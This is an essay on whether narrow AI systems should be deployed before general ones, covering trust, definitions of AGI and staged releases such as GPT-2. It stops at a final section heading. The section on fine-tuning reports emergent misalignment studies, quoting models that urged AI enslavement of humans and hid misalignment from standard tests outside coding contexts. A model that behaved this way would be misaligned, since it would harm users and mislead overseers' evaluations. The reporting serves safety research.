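# Narrow and General AI: Trust, Verification and the Case for Staged Deployment

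## The argument and the terms it uses

A program that reads mammograms accepts only X-ray images of breasts and returns only an estimate of how likely each image is to show cancer. It cannot answer a question about tax, because it has no means of receiving one. A chatbot such as ChatGPT will attempt the tax question, a recipe, a poem, a piece of software and, if someone uploads the image, the mammogram as well. Some people argue that societies should put narrow systems like the mammogram reader into wide use first, and keep general systems like the chatbot, or at least their most powerful successors, out of large-scale use until the public and its institutions have good reason for confidence. The argument is about the order in which developers deploy AI systems, meaning make them available for real work. Someone can accept it and still think that general systems are useful and that narrow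 ones can do harm.

### How developers build each one

Developers of a program that detects cancer in mammograms define its task before they start building it. They collect images for which doctors already know the right answer, for instance from a biopsy, and label each image with that answer. During training, the program estimates the probability of cancer in each image. A formula called a loss function turns the gap between estimate and label into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings, called weights, to reduce that number. A common loss function for yes-or-no questions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the right answer. For an image that does show cancer, an estimate of 90% gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. An estimate of 10% gives a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and leads to a larger correction to the weights. Afterwards,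 the developers test the program on images they kept out of training and count the cancers it missed and the healthy women it flagged. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) stress that accuracy in such a system is the target of training from the outset, not something developers estimate later.

Developers of a chatbot start with no particular task. They first train a model on text, and often pictures and sound, in a stage called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. With text, the model usually learns to predict the next fragment of a passage. The loss function measures how well it does this, not whether it gives sound tax advice, a task nobody specified. Pre-training takes weeks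 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, for mathematics and code, answers that a checker can confirm. Last, they add a chat window, web access, filters and other software. Researchers call what training produces the model and the finished product the system, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

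Narrow and general AI systems incur their costs at different stages. A hospital that wanted its mammogram program to read chest X-rays too would need a new set of labelled images and specialists to train and test the program on them. A chatbot's owner needs only a new prompt for a new task, and Relins and Birks put the marginal cost of each new application at the cost of writing that prompt. But developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

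### Narrow, general-purpose and transformative

A narrow system is an AI system that its developers built and tested for one defined task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends this definition to a few very similar tasks and gives chess, the ranking of web search results and the classification of animal species as examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, counts self-driving cars as narrow. The word therefore describes only the range of tasks, and a narrow system's task can still be difficult and its mistakes harmful.

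*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two main ways developers can keep a system narrow. They can limit its abilities by training it on a restricted dataset for a specific medical or scientific purpose. They can also limit its actions, for example by giving driving software access only to a car's steering and brakes.

A general-purpose model is a trained model that will attempt any task given to it in words or other inputs. The Singapore document also includes systems that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, even if they do not perform all of them at first. The difference between model and system matters because a company can build a general-purpose model into a product with a single function. For example, a hospital could buy a "mammogram reader" that runs on a chatbot's model. Relins and Birks would class that product as general-purpose even if it is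 sold only for reading mammograms.

"Transformative" describes the size of a technology's effect. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, used the word for AI that transforms society by taking over at least half of economically useful work from humans. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include narrow technologies that reach that mark, such as the large collection of specialized AI services envisioned by the researcher Eric Drexler. Being transformative and being general are therefore separate properties. A transformative general system is a general system capable enough to change the economy or society on a very large scale. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches or beats humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some advocates of starting with narrow systems might hold back every general-purpose model, while others might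 hold back only those that are close to transformative.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, use a car navigation system to show how loosely people speak about trust. A driver says she trusts her navigator to find the best route at rush hour, but when it suggests a different road the next morning, she stays on the interstate. Her words express trust but her behavior does not, and neither shows whether the navigator is any good. If it is an outdated model that uses only current traffic data and sends her down local roads that may have filled up by the time she gets there, ignoring it was reasonable. But if an accident has blocked every lane ahead, and her navigator is a newer model that forecasts traffic and would have brought her to work early, her caution left her stuck in traffic.

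The standard definition of trust comes from a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something important, and is willing to depend on that whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust is only involved when the trusting party has something to lose. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows a manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but because they know he will punish them, nobody risks bringing him any.

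Trust belongs to the person who depends on another person or thing, and trustworthiness is whether that other person or thing deserves to be depended on. Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting party good) and integrity (holding to principles that the trusting party accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with technical work but not want him to telephone an important customer. People also vary in how readily they trust in general, which affects how they treat a stranger before they know anything about him.

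Mayer and colleagues were writing about people, and they restricted their definition of trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). For a system that reads mammograms, performance is its record of cancers found and missed. Process is whether its method suits the scanners and patients of a particular clinic. Purpose would come into question if the clinic started using it on images of another organ.

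Lee and See define trust slightly differently, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They strictly distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behavior. In the psychological model they borrow, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by putting them in sequence: a person weighs the attitude (how trustworthy the system seems) against the perceived risk of doing without it, and the result is the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust. Willingness is the sense that matters for an argument about deployment, so trust here means willingness to depend on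 a system or institution whose failure could harm you. Reliance means using a system's output, with or without trust. A delivery driver whose employer requires her to follow a navigation system relies on it every day, even if she thinks it works badly.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. In an example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

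Warranted trust is trust that matches the evidence of trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) makes this more precise by considering what causes the trust. A user might believe a program's predictions because its screens look polished. Good screens and good predictions often go together, since both cost money, but if someone secretly made the predictions worse, this user would trust the program as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted. The paper proposes a test that measures people's trust, changes the real quality of the system, and measures trust again. The more the trust changes with the quality, the more of it was warranted. By this standard, a person can have unwarranted trust in an excellent system and never be harmed by it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023)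 describes trust that fits the system as "appropriate", and such trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they need outside evidence to decide whether to trust it. Jacovi and Miller list three sources: the opinion of experts, the system's behavior once it is in use, and tests on prepared examples. A person who relies on any of these is in effect trusting the evaluation. A test supports trust only to the extent that its cases resemble those the system will handle later. She also needs to know what she is trusting the system to do, because a program can be dependable on images like those in its training data and perform poorly on unusual ones.

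Institutional confidence is the willingness of regulators, insurers, hospitals, courts and similar bodies to approve or depend on a system. It appears in approvals, purchase contracts and insurance premiums, and it can differ from what individuals feel. An ambulance service might adopt a navigation system after a year of trials even though half of its drivers still dislike it. Institutions can also lead individuals to trust. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust without knowing them because the profession is regulated and its members are educated for the role.

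### The five premises

In its full form the argument for narrow systems first runs as follows.

1. People can tell narrow systems apart from general ones, and can keep them narrow.
2. Developers and outside testers can verify narrow systems sooner than general ones.
3. When narrow systems pass verification and then work well, the public and institutions gain confidence in them.
4. The evidence and the confidence carry over to general systems.
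5. Developers and governments can hold general systems back from large-scale use in the meantime.

The conclusion is that societies should deploy narrow systems first and general systems at scale only afterwards. An advocate who moves from "can" to "should" must also believe that the confidence is worth whatever people lose by waiting.

One can accept some of the premises without the others. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where those will do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models. Their position relies on premises 1, 2 and 5 but not on carry-over, because the pause would end when researchers have direct evidence about general-purpose models in police work. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports on a Wall Street Journal interview with Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. According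 to the article, he thinks the most effective way to get ordinary people to accept AI is to have it cure major diseases. That view is close to premises 3 and 4, but it comes with no proposal to hold general systems back. OpenAI rejects the need for premise 5. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successively more capable general systems and learns from each.

If nobody can reliably tell narrow systems from general ones, or if a narrow system can become general with its next software update, it is unclear which systems a rule favoring narrow ones would cover. Companies could sell general-purpose models under single-task labels, and the public would mistake a good safety record for those products as evidence about narrow systems. The remaining premises all refer to narrow or general systems, so this problem would undermine them too.

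If narrow systems take as long to verify as general ones, deploying them first gains no time. An advocate might still argue for deploying them first because a failure in one task does less damage, but that would be a different argument, about limiting harm, and would need its own defense.

Verification might also succeed without changing people's opinions. Hospitals would then have access to mammogram readers that deserve more use than they get, like the controllers in the paper mills. Engineers and regulators could still learn from the results, but verification would not have produced the wider confidence it was meant to. Confidence might instead rise because of advertising or attractive design, but it would then be unwarranted even if the systems were good.

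Premise 4 claims that both the evidence from narrow systems and people's confidence in them carry over to general systems. Either claim can fail without the other. If only the evidence carries over, the public may reject general systems that deserve to be used. If only the confidence carries over, people will depend on general systems because of a record that provides no evidence about those systems, and the policy will have produced overtrust. If neither carries over, society has some good narrow tools, and general systems have to earn confidence from the beginning.

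If general systems cannot be held back, people will form their opinion of AI by using those systems, and the narrow systems will run alongside them. A delay that ends too early has a similar effect. It has to last long enough for testers to verify the narrow systems, and then for those systems to build a record and people to gain confidence in them. A two-year delay helps little if the record takes five years to build.

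The full conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all five at about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). More modest conclusions depend on fewer premises. For example, the advice to choose a narrow tool where a good one exists, because it is quicker to verify, depends only on the first two.

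## Where the line between narrow and general falls

Premise 1 claims that people can tell narrow systems apart from general ones and that they can keep the narrow ones narrow. Discussions of the first claim are often confused because people use "general" to mean "powerful". It helps to separate breadth (the range of tasks a system will do), performance (how well it does them) and autonomy (how much it does without a person directing or checking it). A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. A chess engine plays better than any human but does nothing else. A robot vacuum cleaner works unsupervised but does only one easy job. The first version of ChatGPT would attempt almost anything, but it did most of it little better than an unskilled person and took no action until someone typed a message.

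### How published definitions treat the three properties

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that sorts systems by breadth and performance. One column is for narrow systems, which have a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows compare a system's performance with that of people.

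| Performance | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
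| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT counted as emerging even though it wrote short essays at the competent level. But the grid also lists leading language models in the narrow column, as competent for a subset of tasks. The same model can therefore appear in either column, depending on which tasks someone rates. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, and they leave open which tasks a test of generality should include and how many a system must pass.

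They grade autonomy on a separate scale of six levels, from no AI at all to an agent that works entirely by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a learner driver might need an ordinary car even after fully self-driving ones go on sale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the grid highly for specifying exactly what role autonomy plays. Other definitions combine capability and autonomy. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that this implies a high degree of autonomy. It is unclear whether a system that could do all this work but only answered questions would count as AGI under this definition.

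*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized the grid for treating generality as all or nothing. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The criticism is fair, because breadth comes in degrees. But a regulator deciding which products to allow first would still have to pick the level at which "narrow" ends.

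*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how far models were from this, the paper scored them on ten equally weighted abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, vision and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

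This total mixes breadth with performance. A system with perfect mathematics and no other ability would score 10%, and so would a system that earned one point in each of the ten areas. The first sounds narrow and the second general, but telling them apart requires the ten separate results. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly leave out physical skills and economic value. Autonomy is not one of their ten abilities, although one of the ten includes planning.

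In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties and reserves the term "full" AGI for systems that are high in all of them. His account of narrow AI is the most useful for premise 1. He writes that a narrow system's scope and behavior are predictable, even if its results are not. People know that a top chess program will play chess, though they cannot foresee its every move. With a general-purpose system, they cannot reliably predict even what sorts of things it will do. GPT-4's developers, for example, trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre therefore rejects the idea that language models are narrow because they only predict words, a task that takes many different abilities to do well.

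The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on breadth. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. The definition addresses performance only with the word "competently" and does not mention autonomy. This suits premise 1, because a rule that favors narrow systems needs a test of breadth. Performance and autonomy also affect how much harm a system could do, so an advocate may want to restrict some systems on those grounds too.

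### A chess engine, AlphaFold and a driverless car

Stockfish is easy to classify because it plays only one game. Programs that learn several games are harder to place. Morris and colleagues list AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, as narrow. Aguirre lists MuZero, a later program that also mastered Atari video games, as general-purpose. Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the learning method from the trained program. Each method could learn many games, but DeepMind trained a separate copy of the program for each one.

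Chess also shows that skill at a task reveals little about breadth. *AGI is not a milestone* rates language models as mediocre chess players at best, but imagines a more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code. This successor would play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine. An opponent could not tell the successor from Stockfish, even though it would handle a different task by downloading different software.

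AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does so better than the world's top scientists. Biologists can use those shapes for many purposes, such as designing drugs. It makes more sense to measure breadth by the tasks the system itself performs than by its range of uses, because a microscope would also be broad by that second measure.

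AlphaFold's level of autonomy is debatable. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of their second-highest level, where the AI drives the work and a human offers guidance. That seems too high for a program that needs a scientist to submit each sequence. AlphaFold seems closer to what they call a consultant, which plays a substantial role but only when a human invokes it.

A driverless car combines one task with a great deal of autonomy. Morris and colleagues say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably still be narrow, at the exceptional or superhuman level. It can do little besides steer, accelerate, brake and signal, but there is no such limit on what it may encounter, such as a fallen tree, a parade or a child chasing a ball. Developers can reduce the number of situations the car has to handle by restricting its operating domain, the conditions under which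 it is meant to work, such as certain roads or weather. This doesn't change the number of tasks, so a car that works only in one sunny city is no narrower, in the sense of premise 1, than a car that works everywhere.

### A general-purpose model in single-task packaging

Relins and Birks propose that, for products built on general-purpose models, the distinction between narrow and general AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They argue that every such product inherits certain traits from the model, including open-ended output, biases absorbed from training text, and fluent justifications that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

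Relins and Birks extend the rule to chains of software. Suppose a police force uses a purpose-built program to rank incoming reports by urgency, but a general-purpose model first extracts the time, place and type of incident from each caller's account. If the model misreads an account, the ranking program works from false information. They would treat the whole chain as general-purpose when checking its safety. By the same reasoning, a driverless car would also count as general-purpose if its developer added a general-purpose model to interpret unusual scenes.

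One can object that a model's packaging affects how much harm it can do. Take a mammogram reader that runs on a chatbot's model. The hospital's software sends the model one image at a time with a fixed instruction, accepts only a number from 0 to 100, and discards anything else. The model has no web access. It may be able to write malicious software, but nobody can ask it to, and it has no way of delivering any. *AGI is not a milestone* supports this objection by distinguishing capability, the capacity to solve given tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. It argues that people decide how much power a system gets by designing the environment it works in. Morris and colleagues similarly write that the interface, the task and the user substantially affect risk.

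The objection is right about the range of possible harms but less convincing about errors within the permitted task. The model may produce a wrong number for reasons that would not affect a purpose-built program. For example, because the model can read, a note visible in the image might influence its estimate. Restrictions also achieve much less when the permitted output is prose. A tool that only summarizes police interviews can still leave out an alibi or make a suspect sound aggressive. A vendor can also remove the restrictions without further training, by changing the instruction and the permitted form of the answer.

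Regulators therefore need to know which model is inside a product and what the product lets that model do. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models separately from general-purpose AI systems, which are based on such a model and can themselves serve a variety of purposes. The hospital's product would probably not qualify as a general-purpose system, even though it contains a general-purpose model.

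### Training a general model on one task

A vendor might go beyond packaging and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the one task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that this can change the model's behavior on unrelated subjects instead of making the model narrower. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks held back from training.

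It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking for expired medicines to take. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had trained it to be, while the original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

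In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. The researchers hypothesize that the model generalizes from the apparent intent of an assistant that hands over dangerous code without saying it is dangerous.

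*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly incorrect advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice, so a company that checks its training data only for glaring errors could miss the more harmful examples.

It is less clear how many models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on secure and insecure code, compared the results, and repeated the experiment with a different random seed. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. They point out that Betley's team had picked its main questions because the answers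 were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the main questions.

Larger models seem to be more affected. The two consistently affected models both have more than 200 billion parameters (weights), and the correlation between size and strength of effect across all the models was 0.67. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. Vendors who want the most capable model will tend to choose a large one, so the good results for small models offer them limited reassurance.

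Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. They saved copies of each model every few steps and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before its other behavior deteriorated. The last safe copy had, on average, 93% of the skill that full training would have given it, but in two of the seven affected runs it had only 75% and 87%. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work because they found no such clear separation in the 32-billion-parameter model they tracked through training.

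Stopping early may also hide the problem in some models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen model behaved like the fully trained one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for another remedy, mixing the insecure code with examples of good behavior. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when their instructions set up a coding context. A vendor that ran only the standard tests would have approved them. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the remedies reduced misalignment even in the contexts that still trigger it.

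Nobody yet knows why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) lists three competing explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" the model already has, the model responds to the intent that the data implies, or the training process itself is responsible. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning does more damage on some questions than on others, and that they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. A specialized model's behavior outside its specialty therefore seems to depend partly on what it learned before it was specialized.

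Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on correctly labelled mammograms has no particular reason to expect hostile answers, although Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code. More important for premise 1, the fine-tuned models would still attempt any task, so fine-tuning a general-purpose model on a narrow task does not make the model narrow.

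### Making a model that really is narrow

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two ways to make a truly narrow model. Developers can train it only on the narrow task, or they can start with a general model and remove its other abilities.

They tested the first route with a puzzle. A network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The puzzle has four easy versions, each with its own set of four positions, and a hard version that uses all 16. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the answers to the easy versions, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The answer to the hard version is odd exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ is odd, so a network that has learned the easy versions has to combine only four numbers instead of 16.

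Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the easy and hard versions, and 27 of them learned the hard one. They trained another 40 on the hard version alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. If real tasks have this structure, developers may need broad training to get a good narrow system. Michaud and colleagues concede that the puzzle is contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

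For the second route, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, to specialize it in predicting Python code. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network and then briefly training the remainder to repair the damage. It needed much less data than training a new model from scratch to reach the same quality at the same size. It also beat distillation, in which a small new model learns to imitate a larger one.

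Good small specialists can therefore come from general models, but Michaud and colleagues did not test whether their pruned language models had lost their other skills. Two results give reason to doubt that they had. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model does not store its Python skill in a separate place. In the puzzle, networks pruned to keep one skill could often recover some of another after a little more training. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole groups of weights toward zero solved this in the puzzle, but it might not do the same in a large language model.

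Michaud and colleagues connect the difficulty to an open question about how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. If it is closer to a single all-purpose method, it may be hard to make a narrow model as strong as the general one.

### A usable line

The line between narrow and general AI is still usable, at least for models built for one task from the start. A practical test is what someone would have to do to get the system to perform a different task. They would have to train a new model to replace Stockfish, AlphaFold or a purpose-built mammogram reader, but for a general-purpose model packaged for one task, they would only have to change an instruction and perhaps a filter. This test gives the same answers as Relins and Birks on all the cases above, and a buyer can apply it by asking the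 vendor how the product works. Pruned models remain borderline cases until someone shows that their other skills are gone and do not easily come back.

Defining a system as narrow does not keep it narrow, because its vendor can change the software. Morris and colleagues class Siri as narrow, as does Aguirre. If the maker of a voice assistant like Siri replaced its software with a general-purpose model, customers would have the same device under the same brand name, but the system would no longer be narrow. An approval for a narrow product would therefore have to specify the model inside it and expire when the vendor replaces that model.

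Packaged general-purpose models need their own category. A regulator could reasonably allow the hospital's number-only mammogram reader because its restrictions limit the harm it can do. But the regulator should record that reader's results separately from those of purpose-built readers, so that nobody counts them as evidence about narrow systems.

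## Four ways to stage a deployment, and who argues for each

Staged deployment means releasing a system in limited steps and taking each new step only if the results so far are good enough. A developer can start by limiting the range of tasks, the system's capability, the audience or the operating domain, so knowing which systems are narrow does not settle the order in which to release AI. A hospital that wanted its doctors to use AI could start with any of these limits.

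| Kind of staging | The hospital's first stage | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| By task | A program that only reads mammograms | An assistant that attempts any task doctors give it |
| By capability | An assistant that runs on an older, weaker model | An assistant that runs on the strongest model |
| By audience | Ten doctors use the assistant | All staff use it |
| By operating domain | Doctors use the assistant for routine follow-up visits | They also use it in emergencies |

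If the hospital stages by audience or operating domain, it keeps the same assistant throughout. The early results are direct evidence about that assistant, although they come from fewer doctors or easier cases. If it stages by task or capability, it later switches to a different system, and someone has to argue that results from the old one are still informative. The hospital can also combine the methods, for example by giving ten doctors a weaker assistant for follow-up visits only. A company that promises to release AI gradually could therefore mean several things, most of which do not involve narrow systems.

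### By task: narrow systems first, or narrow systems instead

Demis Hassabis has described a version of staging by task, though AI was not developed that way. In 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, he told *The Guardian* that he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold". In April 2026, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, Cleo Abram read the remark back to him and asked what the world had gained and lost. He said that ideally, the best scientists would have built AGI together in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step. He said this might have taken a decade or two longer, but people would meanwhile have benefited from many narrow systems like AlphaFold, through advances such as cures for cancer, new energy sources or new materials.

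In this plan, the narrow systems provide benefits while everyone waits for AGI. The scientists in the lab would have to establish that AGI is safe, and Hassabis did not tell Abram that the narrow systems' good record would show this. His plan therefore needs general systems to stay out of large-scale use for a long time (premise 5), but it does not need evidence from narrow systems to apply to general ones (premise 4).

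Hassabis was already urging caution a few weeks before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which suggests that his preference for the lab was not just a reaction to a rival getting ahead. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls him saying then that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who do not realize they are handling dangerous material.

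Hassabis also told Abram that the actual course of events had advantages, though he would not have chosen it. Progress has been faster, and ordinary people can use AI that is perhaps three to six months behind what the labs have. He thinks society is probably better off meeting such a large change gradually. Developers also learn more, because no amount of in-house testing can replace millions of people trying a system out. These are arguments for staging by capability.

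Other advocates of narrow systems want them in place of general ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that governments should prevent AGI, partly by capping the computing power developers may use, and that developers should build "Tool AI" instead. He objects to "full" AGI, so his tools could include a general system with little autonomy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, also argues for tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. In 2024, the London campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase would stop anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for 20 years.

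These advocates agree that narrow systems should come first, but not that general systems should follow. If mammogram readers and similar tools worked almost perfectly for ten years, a believer in staging by task would take that as a reason to start deploying general systems, while Aguirre would take it as a reason to think that people can get most of what they want from AI without building AGI.

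The refusal can be temporary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. If AI systems read mammograms well for ten years, public support might increase, but scientists could not learn from that record whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

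### By capability: OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy starts with general systems and holds back only the more capable ones. In 2023 OpenAI argued that deploying less powerful versions first would mean fewer situations where society has only "one shot to get it right". People and policymakers would have time to see what the systems were like, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI added that it would significantly change this plan if deployment came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or fuelling an unsafe race between developers.

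OpenAI restated the policy in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case developers could only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, though others dispute this, and concludes that developers should learn how to make each system safe by deploying the one before it. It concedes that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

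Someone who wants narrow systems first will think this sequence starts in the wrong place, since even its weakest model attempts any task. Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how large each step is. A hospital can count the doctors who have access to its assistant, but the developer of a new model has to estimate its capability from tests and may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

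Staging by capability also requires a developer to stop when it finds a problem. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held off on releasing a new model because its own researchers had raised security concerns, as Huamani (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*. Cases like this are important evidence of whether a company stages its releases for safety, because a company that cared only about sales would also release one improved model after another. Learning from products in use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company's motives mainly by what it does when a release looks profitable but risky.

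### By audience: the release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published the others in order of size over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Smallest | 124 million |
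| May | Second smallest | 355 million |
| August | Second largest | 774 million |
| November | Largest | 1.5 billion |

The schedule in the table shows staging by capability, because everyone received a weaker model before a stronger one. OpenAI also staged the release by audience, sharing the two largest versions with selected research partners from May, before the public received them.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The average score, out of 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest one. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a program that recognized text from the largest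 version about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the largest version had also become less effective, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of it in August.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI describes its caution over GPT-2 as outsized and attributes it to expecting a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this. According to The Decoder, he argues that GPT-2's gradual release already followed iterative deployment, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time.

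The record supports Brundage on the first point. OpenAI released a weaker model, studied how people used it and took the results into account when it released the next one, which is how it describes iterative deployment today. The lack of misuse does not show whether the caution was excessive, just as a negative biopsy does not show that the doctor was wrong to order it. In February 2019 OpenAI could not know what it would learn by November, and it found out through the staged release. If people treat every stage without an accident as proof that the stage was unnecessary, each success will make the next one harder to justify.

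### By operating domain: easy conditions first

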